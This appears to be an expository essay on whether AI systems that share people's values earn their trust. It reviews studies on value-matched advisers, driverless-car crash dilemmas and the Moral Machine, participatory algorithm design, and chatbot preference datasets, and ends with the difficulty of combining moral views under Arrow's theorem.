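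Li and Xu (2025), in *Differences in Value Alignment Effects Between Human-AI Interaction and Interpersonal Interaction*, controlled the match in values more successfully. In one of their experiments, 116 young adults in China filled in a values questionnaire and then saw charts comparing their profile with those of two advisers, one with values close to theirs and one with values far from theirs. The advisers were AI systems for half the participants and people for the other half. Participants then read problems in finance, healthcare and human resources and said whose advice they would seek and follow. They strongly preferred the adviser with matching values. The average preference for following the matching AI was about 1.6 times the standard deviation of the answers, a very large effect by the standards of psychology.

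The experiment's design probably explains much of the effect's size. The advisers differed only in the chart, so participants had no other basis for choosing, and many must have guessed what the experiment was about. A real adviser would also have a record of being right or wrong.

On questions of value, sharing a participant's values helped an AI adviser less than it helped a human one. Li and Xu suggest that such questions remind people that an AI has no genuine values. Participants also favoured the adviser who shared their values about as much on questions of fact as on questions of value. Shared values are a poor reason to expect an adviser to be right about a fact, so a system that displays them could lead people to rely on it more than its accuracy justifies.

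### Cars that choose whom to hit

The experiments on driverless cars are mostly based on the trolley problem, a thought experiment in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. Utilitarians favour the diversion because it saves more lives. In these experiments, "deontologists" are people who condemn deliberately harming the one person.

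Yokoi and Nakayachi (2021), in *Trust in Autonomous Cars*, ran three experiments with 128, 71 and 196 participants. They varied whether a human or the car itself drove, and whether that driver shared the participant's moral belief. Sharing a utilitarian belief strongly raised trust in the car, but sharing a deontological belief had no detectable effect.

The null result deserves little weight because the samples were small. An experiment that splits 71 people into two nearly equal groups has only slightly more than a 50% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation. A later online experiment with 609 participants found that both kinds of agreement raised trust.

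The larger experiment also found that participants trusted a driverless car less because they thought it could not feel sympathy for potential victims. In earlier research, participants who preferred the deontological choice trusted the car less than a human driver even when the car made that choice. For some people, a machine that acts on their values still lacks something they want from a moral agent. This fits Annette Baier's view of trust as reliance on another's goodwill.

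A weakness of all this research is that it treats agreement with a single decision in a single crash as a shared value. Participants never had to ride in the car, and those who say they trust it may only mean that they approve of what it did.

*Research on the influence and mechanism of human–vehicle moral matching on trust* (2023), by contrast, reports that utilitarians put more trust in a car that acted against their values. Researchers in Beijing selected 200 people whose questionnaire answers marked them as clearly utilitarian or deontological. Each participant watched a video in which a car either swerved, killing one person to save five, or stayed on course and killed the five. On a five-point trust scale, utilitarians gave the car that stayed on course an average of 3.80 and the one that swerved 3.36. Given the reported group sizes and the spread of answers, a difference this large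 would arise by chance one or two times in a hundred. Deontological participants scored the cars almost equally, at 2.99 for the one that stayed on course and 3.08 for the one that swerved.

The researchers attribute the result to self-interest. People who judge their own actions by consequences may still prefer a partner who sticks to rules, because such a partner is less likely to sacrifice them. This is psychologically plausible but fits the experiment poorly, because both videos set five people in the road against one, and neither car had to choose whether to sacrifice its passenger.

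The moral labels are doubtful too. To confirm each participant's moral type, the researchers asked whether she would secretly report a friend's mistake at work to beat him in an election, and counted reporting him as the utilitarian answer. But a utilitarian who cares equally about everyone's welfare has no special reason to do that, so the experiment may have compared self-interested people with loyal ones. The published account also has inconsistencies. One passage states that utilitarians trusted the utilitarian car most, which contradicts the averages, and the text and the table give different numbers of participants of each type. The study is a reason to doubt that matching values always raise trust, but it gives little support to the idea that a mismatch raises it.

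### From stated trust to changed decisions

In *How does Value Similarity affect Human Reliance in AI-Assisted Ethical Decision Making?*, Narayanan, Yu and colleagues (2023) measured whether people changed their minds, which is closer to behaviour than saying they trust a machine. Participants faced ethical dilemmas about who should receive a kidney. Some received no AI recommendation, some received recommendations from an AI with ethical preferences similar to their own, and some received them from an AI with different preferences. The dissimilar AI had the larger overall effect on decisions, but when participants disagreed with the AI, they were more likely to follow the similar AI's recommendation.

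These two results are compatible, because an AI whose preferences differ from people's will disagree with them more often. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it disagrees in half of all cases and people defer to it in a fifth of those. It then changes 10 per cent of decisions. If an AI with similar preferences disagrees in only 15 per cent of cases and people defer to it in a third of those, it changes 5 per cent. The share of decisions an AI changes is therefore a poor measure of how much people trust it.

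Narayanan and colleagues also found that the effect depended on the AI's recommendations displaying ethical values similar to the participants' own, not on participants perceiving the AI as similar to themselves. If the same is true of other systems, a company would gain little by announcing that its product shares its customers' values and more by showing them a series of decisions they agree with. Li and Xu's participants did respond to a chart alone, but they were shown no decisions.

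It can be reasonable to defer to a like-minded adviser. When an adviser that usually agrees with someone objects, the objection may point to something she missed. But someone could also use this habit of deferring to sway her on a hard case, by first building up agreement on easy ones.

### Which of a person's values?

Even if shared values raise trust, a carmaker has to know which of a customer's values to match. In *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (2016), Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan reported that people tend to approve of cars that minimise deaths, even when that means sacrificing the passengers. They found that people would like others to ride in such cars but would themselves rather ride in cars that protect their passengers above all else.

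It is a dilemma because each person's safest choice makes everyone less safe. Suppose every car has the same small chance p of having to kill either its one passenger or five pedestrians, and everybody is sometimes a passenger and sometimes a pedestrian. If all cars protect their passengers, each person's risk of dying this way is 5p. If all cars minimise deaths, it falls to p. But one person who buys a protective car while everyone else keeps cars that minimise deaths cuts her own risk to roughly zero, since no car will sacrifice her. Everybody has the same incentive, and if everybody acts on it, the risk returns to 5p.

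A law requiring all cars to minimise deaths would remove the temptation. *MIT's moral machine project is a psychological roadblock to self-driving cars* (Furey and Hill, 2020) quotes Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan on two difficulties with such a law. Most people seemed to disapprove of it, and it might delay the adoption of driverless cars so much that more people would die because of the delay than the law would save.

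"A car that reflects my values" could therefore mean the car I would buy, the car I want other people to have, or the car I think the law should require. The same person can consistently want a different car in each case. A company that matches its cars to what customers buy would then reflect their values as buyers while violating their values about what other people should have or what the law should require. A cyclist has even less reason to be reassured, because the car would reflect the values of the person inside it.

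Some of the unease people report about machines making moral choices may also reflect a belief that other people are uneasy. Caro-Burnett and Kaneko (2021), in *Is Society Ready for A.I. Ethical Decision Making?*, asked 529 people, most of them university students in seven countries, to rate drivers' decisions in unavoidable crashes. On average, participants rated AI and human drivers about the same. But when asked directly whether it was acceptable for driverless cars to make ethical decisions, they agreed less than they did for experienced human drivers, by about 0.8 stars out of five. Telling participants to ignore what society might think cut that gap roughly in half.

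### Does talking about dilemmas put people off?

Furey and Hill think the social dilemma arises largely from badly chosen examples. They argue that the Moral Machine, an online project that collected people's judgments about crashes of this kind, shows people only cases in which saving the greater number seems right, and they offer others in which it does not. Most people think it wrong to push a large man in front of a trolley to save five others, and most think a parent may save her own four children instead of five strangers. Furey and Hill also imagine a car that must hit either a vehicle whose occupant is wearing a seatbelt or one whose occupant is not. Minimising deaths would mean hitting the person with the seatbelt, who is more likely to survive, and so penalising that person for taking a precaution.

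Furey and Hill conclude from these cases that moral programming is not the same as minimising deaths, and that what people consider moral need not conflict with what they will buy. They also argue that the project, by making rare crashes vivid, has persuaded people that they must choose between a moral car and one that protects their families. They think this delays adoption and will lead to more deaths, because most crashes result from human error and almost none resemble the trolley problem. Even a car that chose wrongly in every dilemma would save many lives overall.

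Furey and Hill's examples show that morality involves more than counting deaths, but they don't remove the conflict. Even if a parent may save her own children before strangers, it doesn't follow that a manufacturer may sell her a car that would kill five of other people's children to save one of hers. Someone could agree with Furey and Hill about every example, disapprove of that car, and still want to own it.

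The claim about public opinion is weaker still. Furey and Hill cite the project's popularity and its high ranking in internet searches on the ethics of self-driving cars as evidence of its influence, but neither shows that people who saw the dilemmas became less willing to ride in such cars. They consider the objection that public discussion of such cases was under way by 2012, four years before the project began, and reply that the misunderstanding needs correcting whatever its source. That reply is reasonable, but in making it they give up much of the charge that the project created the problem. Few people in the October 2025 British survey named ethical dilemmas as a concern, so the dilemmas can hardly be the main thing keeping the public out of driverless cars.

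A second experiment by Caro-Burnett and Kaneko bears on the related worry that raising the subject of machine ethics puts people off. Before rating an AI driver's decisions, some participants learned that "the government" had allowed driverless cars to make ethical decisions, some voted on whether it should, and others heard nothing about the policy. Across the whole sample, hearing about the policy made almost no difference to the ratings. But every participant then looked at fifteen crashes, so the experiment cannot show how seeing crashes affects people's willingness to ride.

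Caro-Burnett and Kaneko remark that society seems better off not discussing a self-driving car's priorities, but that it will have to eventually. Silence is also risky, because somebody sets those priorities whether or not the public hears about them. Cruise's trouble with regulators after its robotaxi dragged a pedestrian shows how bad an omission can look once it is discovered.

### Helping to build the system

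A developer can let people help with the design instead of guessing their values. The psychologist Tom Tyler and others have found that people will accept decisions they dislike if they consider the procedure fair. If that applies to machines, taking part might raise trust even among people who do not get the rule they wanted.

The best-known attempt to give people a say in an algorithm is WeBuildAI, which Min Kyung Lee and colleagues described in 2019. They worked with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity whose volunteers collect surplus food from donors and drive it to organisations that serve people in need. Someone has to decide where each donation goes. The nearest organisation is easiest for the volunteer, but a more distant one may serve poorer people or may have received nothing for weeks.

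Donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and the charity's staff took part. Participants compared pairs of possible recipients that differed in distance, poverty and other respects, and chose which one should get the donation. A program used these choices to learn a model of each person's priorities. Participants could also write their own rules and decide whether those rules or the learned model represented them better. When a donation came in, each person's model ranked the possible recipients, and a voting method called the Borda count combined the rankings into a recommendation.

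Participants felt confident that the models represented their beliefs. Lee and colleagues reported that the process made the algorithm seem fairer to participants and improved how the food was distributed. Building the models also revealed inconsistencies in how the charity's staff had been making decisions.

This is encouraging, but it was a case study of a small group, and people who give their time to such a project probably already like the charity. It is also hard to tell how much they were responding to taking part and how much to getting a better algorithm. Separating the two would require a similar group that received the same algorithm without helping to build it. A food charity is also a fairly easy case because everyone involved wants hungry people to eat, whereas groups such as motorists and cyclists have less in common.

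### What everyone else thinks

Most people affected by a system will never help design it, and at most will hear that somebody else did. *The importance of effectiveness versus transparency and stakeholder involvement in citizens' perception* (König, Felfeli and colleagues, 2022) reports two experiments, with more than 3,000 participants in all, that measured how much the German public values hearing about such involvement.

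Participants made ten choices. Each time they could pick one of two algorithms or no algorithm at all. The algorithms predicted burglaries or, in part of the larger experiment, skin cancer, and they differed in four ways:

| Feature | Options |
|---|---|
| Stakeholder involvement | None; stakeholders give opinions; stakeholders give consent |
| Transparency | Only the software company understands the system; the organisation using it does too; independent experts test it |
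| Effectiveness | 5, 10 or 15 per cent of cases found, or 85, 90 or 95 per cent |
| Yearly cost per household | €6, €12 or €18 |

Involvement and transparency both made people more likely to choose an algorithm, but effectiveness mattered most. On average, participants preferred an algorithm that caught 10 per cent of burglaries, with no transparency and no involvement, to having no algorithm. Whether stakeholders had given their consent or only their opinions made no detectable difference, so a developer who cared only about public approval would have no reason to ask for consent instead of opinions.

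König and colleagues conclude that people will give up transparency and involvement for small gains in effectiveness, but these gains can also be seen as large. In the burglary experiment, transparency was worth about 4.5 percentage points of effectiveness, which would almost double the detection rate of an algorithm that starts by catching 5 per cent of burglaries. At high levels of effectiveness, people wanted more than 6 points for giving up transparency. Raising detection of skin cancer from 85 to 91 per cent would cut missed cases from 15 to 9 in every hundred.

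The statistical model leads to the same conclusion, that people value transparency a good deal and involvement somewhat less, but value catching burglars and finding cancers more. In the model, each feature of an algorithm adds to its utility score U, and people choose algorithm A over algorithm B in the ratio e^(U(A) − U(B)) to 1. One percentage point of effectiveness adds about 0.15 to the score, so transparency, which is worth 4.5 points, adds about 0.68 (4.5 × 0.15). Of two otherwise identical algorithms, people would therefore choose the transparent one about twice as often (e^0.68 ≈ 2).

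This seems to conflict with the German finding that trust in the organisation using an algorithm matters more than the algorithm's performance. That may be because the choice experiment never asked people to compare organisations, so someone who distrusted the police could not show it by choosing an algorithm run by someone else. Participants also had no particular reason to think the system would harm them, and König and colleagues acknowledge that people may care more about accountability when it does.

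Political scientists have more experience with the effect of other people's participation, because they have studied mini-publics, which are panels of ordinary citizens who examine an issue and make recommendations. *Scaling Up* (Germann et al., 2022) reports a survey experiment with 1,309 people in Ireland. Mini-publics raised perceived legitimacy in the wider public, but mostly only when the authorities followed the panel's advice. When the panel was overruled, it made no difference whether elected representatives or voters in a referendum had done it. Perceived legitimacy rose mainly among people with low trust in politics, the people a distrusted AI company would most need to win over. But a company that consulted the public and then rejected its advice could expect little gain in legitimacy.

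Ireland may be a favourable place for such panels, since citizens' assemblies there have helped prepare for well-known referendums. *Do Voters Trust Deliberative Minipublics?* (Már and Gastil, 2021) describes survey experiments in three US states on the Citizens' Initiative Review, in which a panel studies a ballot measure and reports to other voters. On average, respondents were unsure about the panels or inclined to distrust them. Specific information about the panels' design did not make them seem more legitimate. One result suggests that learning about balanced testimony from partisans lowered trust, perhaps because it reminded people of the party conflict they hoped the panel would avoid.

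The American and Irish results are compatible. Germann et al. found that a panel can make a decision seem more legitimate, and Már and Gastil found that explaining how well designed the panel was adds nothing. The long accounts that some AI developers publish of their consultation methods may therefore be useful mainly to specialists.

Már and Gastil also found that the panels improved voters' knowledge and influenced their choices more than an ordinary voter pamphlet did, and that these effects hardly depended on whether voters trusted the panel. People can apparently use advice from a source they don't trust much, so the number of people who use an AI assistant or a robotaxi is weak evidence of how many trust it.

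### A vote, and a sense of control

In their second experiment, Caro-Burnett and Kaneko asked some of their 563 participants, in Bolivia, India, Japan and the United States, to vote in a mock referendum on letting driverless cars make ethical decisions. The researchers did not count the votes, and the proposal always passed. In Japan and the United States, people who had voted rated the car's crash decisions about 0.28 stars higher, on a five-star scale, than people who had heard nothing about the policy. In Bolivia and India, they rated them about 0.22 stars lower. Even participants in Japan and the United States who had voted against the proposal gave somewhat higher ratings than people who had not voted.

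The researchers attribute the contrast to the quality of political institutions, since a vote organised by a government people distrust may not reassure them. This fits the idea that trust in a machine depends partly on trust in the people behind it, but two countries on each side are too few to establish it. Japan and the United States differ from Bolivia and India in many other ways. The researchers also recruited university students in Bolivia and Japan and paid online workers in India and the United States. Their significance tests treat each country as a cluster, and with only four clusters such tests tend to make results look more certain than they are. Participants also voted on whether cars should make ethical decisions at all, not on which values the cars should follow.

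Having a say in a system might matter to people for reasons other than trust. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, gave people in the United Kingdom descriptions of tax, welfare and bail decisions that officials made with or without AI. When the description emphasised efficiency, AI raised trust in government but lowered people's sense of control. Both fell sharply when the description emphasised that the AI's decisions were hard to understand, challenge or reverse.

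So efficient machines might gain the public's trust while leaving people feeling they have less say in decisions that affect them. That would help explain why people who had ridden in a driverless car were far more comfortable with the idea than those who hadn't, but just as likely to want their communities to have a say in how AI is used in transport.

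## How far do people agree about what machines should do?

Giving the public a say in how machines are designed would change little if people already agreed about what machines should do. The largest attempts to measure agreement concern how driverless cars should act in fatal crashes and how chatbots should answer everyday questions. Researchers found some shared views in both cases, but how much agreement they find depends on the questions they ask and the answers they allow.

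### Principles, priorities and cases

People can agree on a general principle, for example that a chatbot should comfort a grieving user. They can agree on how that principle ranks against others, for example that comforting the user matters more here than correcting the user's mistakes. They can also agree on what the chatbot should say to a particular user at a given moment.

People who agree on a principle often disagree about a particular case. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who tells a chatbot, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would want a reply about the strength the user can draw from faith, while others would want a secular one saying that healing takes time. Both groups may agree that comfort comes first and still dislike each other's preferred reply.

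People who hold different principles can also agree about a particular case. Suppose a car must hit either three children crossing legally or one old man crossing against the light. People who count lives, people who favour the young and people who favour the law-abiding would all spare the children. If the old man had the green light and the children did not, the people who put the law first would spare him instead. Researchers who ask about only a few cases can therefore mistake a coincidence for a shared norm. Surveys about principles have a different problem, because they can find more agreement than a designer can use.

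### Forty million decisions

The Moral Machine, the website that Furey and Hill blame for putting people off driverless cars, opened in June 2016. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) report the results in *The Moral Machine experiment*. By December 2017 about 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories had made 39.61 million decisions, in ten languages.

Users saw two pictures of a driverless car whose brakes had failed. The car stayed on course in one picture and swerved in the other, and a different group of characters died in each. In one dilemma, staying on course would kill two elderly men and an elderly woman who were crossing against the signal, while swerving would kill the car's three passengers, a man, a woman and a boy. Users clicked on the outcome they preferred.

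Each group had one to five characters, from a cast of 20 that included babies, doctors, athletes, homeless people, criminals, dogs and cats. A session had 13 dilemmas: two on each of six attributes (species, number, age, fitness, gender and social status) and one that was entirely random. Every dilemma also randomly varied who was in the car, whether the pedestrians were crossing legally, and which group would die if the car did nothing. This gave about 26 million possible dilemmas, so users rarely saw the same one twice.

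Because so much varied at random, Awad and colleagues could estimate the effect of one attribute while the others averaged out. For age, they subtracted the probability that users spared older characters from the probability that they spared younger ones:

ΔP = P(spared, if younger) − P(spared, if older) = 0.49

When a younger group faces an older one and only one can survive, the two probabilities of being spared add up to 1, so users spared the younger group about 74.5% of the time and the older group about 25.5%. Age had the third-largest effect, after species and number. The table lists the nine attributes from strongest to weakest and shows how each preference varied between three clusters of countries.

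| Attribute | Whom users tended to spare | Variation between clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Species | Humans over pets | Much weaker in the Southern cluster |
| Number | The larger group | Some |
| Age | The young over the elderly | Weaker in the Eastern cluster, stronger in the Southern |
| Law | People crossing legally | Little |
| Social status | People of higher status | Weaker in the Eastern cluster, stronger in the Southern |
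| Fitness | The fit over the large | Strong in the Southern cluster |
| Gender | Women over men | Strong in the Southern cluster |
| Place | Pedestrians over passengers | Little |
| Action | Whoever survives if the car stays on course | Some |

Awad and colleagues suggest that the preferences for humans over animals, for larger numbers and for the young could serve as building blocks for machine ethics. The first is the strongest, but even it apparently has an exception for criminals. When they compared single characters, babies, girls, boys and pregnant women ranked highest, while criminals ranked below dogs and just above cats.

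Nearly half a million users also answered questions about their age, education, gender, income, politics and religion. None of these characteristics reversed a preference. Men and women both tended to spare women, for example, though women did so more. Large groups therefore have average preferences in the same direction, but people within each group may still disagree a great deal.

### Where countries part

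Awad and colleagues grouped the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents into three clusters, based on how similar their nine preferences were. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe. The Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. The Southern cluster consists of Latin America, France and some places with French influence.

The clusters are easy to overinterpret because they are based on standardised scores, which measure how far a country is above or below the average country. A low score for sparing the young means the preference is weaker than average, but people there may still spare the young more often than the old. Users in nearly all countries favoured women, for instance, but by different amounts.

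The differences between countries are related to their cultures, institutions and economies. The more a country's culture differed from that of the United States, the more its moral preferences differed from American ones, with a correlation of 0.49 across 72 countries. People in individualistic cultures had a stronger preference for saving the larger group. People in richer countries with stronger legal institutions were less willing to spare pedestrians who crossed illegally, and people in more unequal countries had a stronger preference for saving characters of higher status. Awad and colleagues treat these patterns as a sign that the answers are meaningful, but do not claim to know what causes the patterns.

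Public preferences also conflict with expert advice. In 2017 a German government commission published ethical rules for automated driving. Rule 7 puts human life above animal life, which most Moral Machine users would accept. Rule 9 leaves open whether a car may sacrifice a few people to save many, but prohibits any distinction based on personal features such as age. In *Crowdsourcing Moral Machines*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues describe such discrepancies between the public, the experts and the citizens of different countries.

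"The Moral Machine Experiment" advises that a government that refuses to give children special status should be ready to explain why, and should expect a backlash the day a driverless car sacrifices a child. The paper doesn't conclude that governments should let cars favour children. Whether popular preferences have any moral authority is a separate question from what those preferences are.

### Who answered, and what they could not choose

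Moral Machine users chose to visit the site, and most were men, had been to college and were in their twenties or thirties. A sample of millions makes random error negligible but doesn't correct this bias. Awad and colleagues reweighted their American data to match the population by age, gender, income and education, and the direction and order of the effects barely changed. Reweighting can't correct for differences nobody measured, such as an interest in driverless cars or moral puzzles.

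Two critics of the experiment, Bigman and Gray (2020), provide better reassurance about its sample. For *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, they surveyed 2,352 people in samples designed to resemble the American and British populations. About half had to choose whom a car should save, as on the website, and their answers closely matched the Moral Machine's. Self-selection therefore seems not to have distorted the main results much, at least in these two countries.

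The other half of Bigman and Gray's participants had a third option, to treat the two groups' lives equally. Most chose it on every question except whether to save more people or fewer. Among participants who had to choose between men and women, 87.7 per cent saved women, but when equal treatment was an option, 97.9 per cent chose it. About 80 per cent wanted cars to treat children and the elderly equally.

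Awad and colleagues pointed out in their reply to Bigman and Gray that users who thought age irrelevant could have ignored it when choosing. If enough of them had done so, the preference for the young would have disappeared. If 80 per cent of users had ignored age, the other 20 per cent could have produced a ΔP of at most 0.20, even if they had always spared the young. The actual figure was 0.49. Either the two groups of participants held different views, or many people who want cars to ignore age do not ignore it themselves when shown a picture of a child.

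In their reply, Awad and colleagues also object to the wording of Bigman and Gray's main study, where the first two options mentioned killing and the equal-treatment option did not. They note that "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people" would describe the same policy and sound much worse. Bigman and Gray had partly dealt with this in a second study of 843 Americans, where the equal-treatment option was for the car to decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Large majorities still wanted the car to ignore gender (92.6 per cent), fitness (88.8 per cent) and status (84.7 per cent). But support for equal treatment fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half the questions, and 53.1 per cent now preferred to spare people who obeyed the law.

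After judging 13 dilemmas, users in Awad and colleagues' study could move a slider for each attribute to show how much it should matter, with the midpoint meaning equal treatment. Among 585,531 users, the preferences for humans, larger numbers, the young and the law-abiding remained strong. The most common answer was equal treatment on gender, fitness, passengers versus pedestrians, and swerving versus staying on course. The one clear reversal was on social status, where users had favoured the better-off in the dilemmas but chose equal treatment on the slider.

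The sliders are a weaker test than they appear. Each slider was preset to an estimate of the user's preference, based on the choices she had just made, which may have anchored her answer. Users had also spent the whole session choosing between lives, whereas Bigman and Gray's participants could choose equal treatment from the start.

Together, the studies suggest that most people want cars to ignore gender, fitness and status, and that people prefer saving more lives whichever method a study uses. It is unclear whether they want cars to consider age. A forced choice shows which way people lean, but researchers have to ask about policy to learn whether people want that preference built into a car.

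Agreement that a car should "treat equally" also doesn't settle what the car should do. It could treat everyone equally by staying in its lane, choosing at random, or saving the larger group whoever its members are. In Bigman and Gray's third study, 89.9 per cent of 993 Americans preferred a car that considered only features of the situation, such as the number of people, to one that also considered who they were. But participants could not choose a car that ignored numbers too. *Trolleys, crashes, and perception*, a survey of the debates about driverless cars, describes a finding that people want the car to stay in its lane and brake hard by default, whether or not this gives the best outcome. Moral Machine users could not express that view because the car's brakes had failed in the scenarios they were shown.

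### Quick clicks and moral judgments

Another objection to the Moral Machine is that a quick click is not a moral judgment, because a moral judgment has to be one a person would stand by after thinking about it. John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), based moral theory on "considered judgments" and excluded judgments people make hesitantly, in fear, or with something to gain. Users of the website didn't have to give reasons or hear opposing arguments, and some were probably playing, since the site was presented as a sort of game and gave them a summary of their choices to share with friends.

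Carelessness probably doesn't explain the main results, because users who opened the optional written descriptions of the dilemmas showed the same preferences, only somewhat stronger. But people can read carefully without reflecting on their choices. The reversal on social status is better evidence for the objection, because it suggests that some users rejected a pattern in their own choices once they could say directly what should matter.

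It is also hard to tell from 13 clicks what principle, if any, a person was following. *Normative uncertainty and societal preferences* builds a moral profile of each of 51,122 Moral Machine users by counting how often their choices followed or disregarded various principles. Such a profile can show whether someone's choices are consistent with a theory, but not that the person holds it, since the same choice often fits several theories, as in the case of the three children and the old man.

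Quick answers can still tell us something about morality. People often judge quickly that an act is cruel, and many of them would say the same after an hour's thought. But the experiment doesn't show which of the preferences it recorded would hold up after that much thought. Behavioral Scientist's *Why We Should Crowdsource AI Ethics (and How to Do So Responsibly)* defends large online studies as an addition to opinion polls and public comment periods. Unreflective answers are useful for that purpose because people's first reaction to a fatal crash will also be unreflective, but such answers are a poor basis for a rule that has to be defended to the victims' families.

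The dilemmas also left out uncertainty, which is most of what makes driving decisions hard. Users knew for certain who everybody was and who would die, but neither would be certain on a real road. People who agree that a car should spare a child might disagree about how far it should swerve to avoid a shape that has a 30 per cent chance of being a child.

### What people want from a chatbot

Chatbots allow a more direct test, because people can read the machine's actual answers and say which they prefer. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, recruited 1,500 English speakers born in 75 countries, including samples that roughly matched the British and American populations. They held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models in November and December 2023.

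Before the conversations, participants rated the importance of various qualities in a chatbot on a scale from 0 to 100. They broadly agreed on factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness, which had average scores between 86 and 89 and standard deviations of 14 to 16. They were much more divided on whether a chatbot should be aligned with their own values, with an average score of 54 and a standard deviation of 26. This casts some doubt on the hope that shared values will earn trust, since many people apparently do not think it important for a chatbot to share theirs.

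Kirk and colleagues then asked participants to choose their own topics for two conversations about anything, two about something that reflected their values, and two about something controversial. Up to four models answered each opening message, and participants rated each answer on a scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect" before continuing with the model they had rated highest.

These ratings might differ only because people asked about different things. To check, Kirk and colleagues looked at groups of people who had opened with nearly the same message. Seven religious and seven irreligious participants, for example, had asked "Does God exist?" People still preferred different answers. Fourteen people are too few to show that religion explains the difference, but the example shows how people can agree that answers should be factual and helpful yet disagree about an actual answer.

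No model was the first choice of a majority. In the American sample, the most popular model had a 45 per cent chance of coming first against three others picked at random, compared with the 25 per cent it would have had if people liked all the models equally.

This figure doesn't measure moral disagreement, because people also prefer answers for their length or layout, and they gave models lower scores for refusing to answer. Regional differences are also hard to interpret. One model ranked seven places higher among African participants and another ranked seven places lower among Asian participants, but rankings also varied a good deal between random groups of 100 people. The conversations overrepresent disagreement because Kirk and colleagues asked for controversial topics.

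### Everyday questions

Zhang and colleagues, most of them at Meta, studied everyday requests instead, such as advice on public speaking or a funny wedding toast. YouGov recruited a nationally representative sample of 3,000 people in each of five countries (the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India). Each person saw 20 of 60 requests and chose among four answers to each.

One of the four answers was the default from Llama 3.3, a model made by Meta. The researchers selected the other three to differ on a scale of values. For most requests, this was one of two scales from the World Values Survey, a long-running international study. One runs from traditional values, such as religion and deference to authority, to secular-rational ones. The other runs from "survival" values, which stress economic and physical security, to "self-expression" values, which stress individual autonomy and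 tolerance. An answer scored 0 at one end, 1 at the other and 0.5 if it was balanced, and a person's position was the average score of the answers they chose.

People's positions varied widely around the middle in all five countries, and the spread was similar in each. In the World Values Survey, these scales separate countries fairly well. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the differences between countries were weaker in their study because it concerned help with ordinary tasks, whereas the World Values Survey asks about God, abortion and national pride. Bautista and colleagues also found that most of the variation in attitudes to AI lies within countries.

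The researchers then gave the same requests to 21 language models and had another model, GPT-4o, judge the values in the answers. In English, nearly all the models gave answers that favoured secular-rational and self-expression values. Only 41 per cent of people were at or above the lowest model's score on both scales. In Hindi, some models moved towards traditional and survival values. The models date from early 2025 or before, so newer ones may behave differently.

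People's scores vary more than the models' partly because each person's score averages far fewer answers, so chance affects it more. About 14 of each person's 20 requests used these two scales. Americans picked the default answer 61 per cent of the time, and the main analysis left those choices out, which leaves five or six per person (14 × 0.39 ≈ 5.5), or fewer than three for each scale. Someone who chose at random among answers scoring 0, 0.5 and 1 would have a standard deviation of 0.41 on a single choice and about 0.25 on an average of 2.7 choices. People with no firm preferences would therefore also have spread widely around the middle. Chance does not explain why nearly all the models lean the same way.

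The default answer was also popular. People choosing at random among four options would pick it 25 per cent of the time, but Italians picked it 53 per cent of the time, the French 51, Brazilians 45 and Indians 35. Many people evidently like the answers that models already give, although Americans like them much more than Indians do. Some may have chosen the default because it was better written, regardless of its values.

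### Answers nobody sees

The models' narrow range matters for preference training because raters can only choose among the answers they see. Zhang and colleagues found that a set of four ordinary answers to the same request included a traditional one only 15 per cent of the time, and one expressing survival values 30 per cent of the time. A rater who would have liked a traditional answer usually has to pick a secular one, and her choice then looks like support for secular answers. Moral Machine users who wanted equal treatment similarly had to choose among options that didn't offer it.

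The models could give other answers. When the researchers asked a model to write four answers that represented diverse values, the share of sets with a traditional answer rose to 60 per cent, and the share with a survival answer to 53 per cent. They also trained models towards each end of the two scales, using opening messages from PRISM. Training with PRISM's original answers, which came from 21 different models, hardly changed the models' behaviour. With deliberately varied answers from a single model, the trained versions beat the original models in about 70 to 90 per cent of comparisons. GPT-4o did the choosing and scoring in these tests, so they show that models can be trained towards such preferences, but they don't show whether people would like the results.

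Zhang and colleagues used the same method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. Two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English, and 44 per cent of the comparisons include an explanation of the choice in the person's own words. At least ten people judged the answers to each of 2,582 opening messages, so researchers can see how far people disagree about a particular answer without guessing from their general values.

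## What goes wrong when many moral views are combined into one rule?

A designer who knows exactly how people disagree still has to decide what the machine will do. That requires an aggregation rule, a procedure that turns many people's judgments into one ranking or decision. Majority voting is the obvious choice and works well with two options, but with three or more it may produce no winner.

### A majority that goes in circles

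Suppose a town must choose a moral rule for its driverless buses. The options are to save the most lives (A), to favour the law-abiding (B) or to share risk equally (C). The town has three groups of equal size, with these rankings:

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | A | B | C |
| Two | B | C | A |
| Three | C | A | B |

Two of the three groups prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Whichever rule the town adopts, two-thirds of its people would prefer the same alternative. Each person's ranking is consistent, and the circle appears only when the town combines the rankings.

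The town could vote in rounds, but then whoever sets the order picks the winner. If A faces B first, A wins and then loses to C. If B faces C first, B wins and then loses to A. If C faces A first, C wins and then loses to B. A company that consulted the public this way could get whichever rule it wanted by choosing the order, even if everyone voted honestly.

### Arrow's theorem

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the trouble goes well beyond majority voting. He considered every procedure that takes people's rankings of three or more options and returns a ranking for the group. A good procedure, he thought, should meet these conditions:

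- It works whatever rankings people submit.
- It ranks all the options, without going in circles.
- If everybody prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- The group's order of two options depends only on how people rank those two, and not on where they place a third.
- No single person's ranking decides the result regardless of what everyone else thinks.

No procedure meets all of these conditions. Majority voting on each pair of options can go in circles, as it does in the town. The Borda count, which combined people's priorities at the Pittsburgh food charity, avoids circles but violates the condition about third options.

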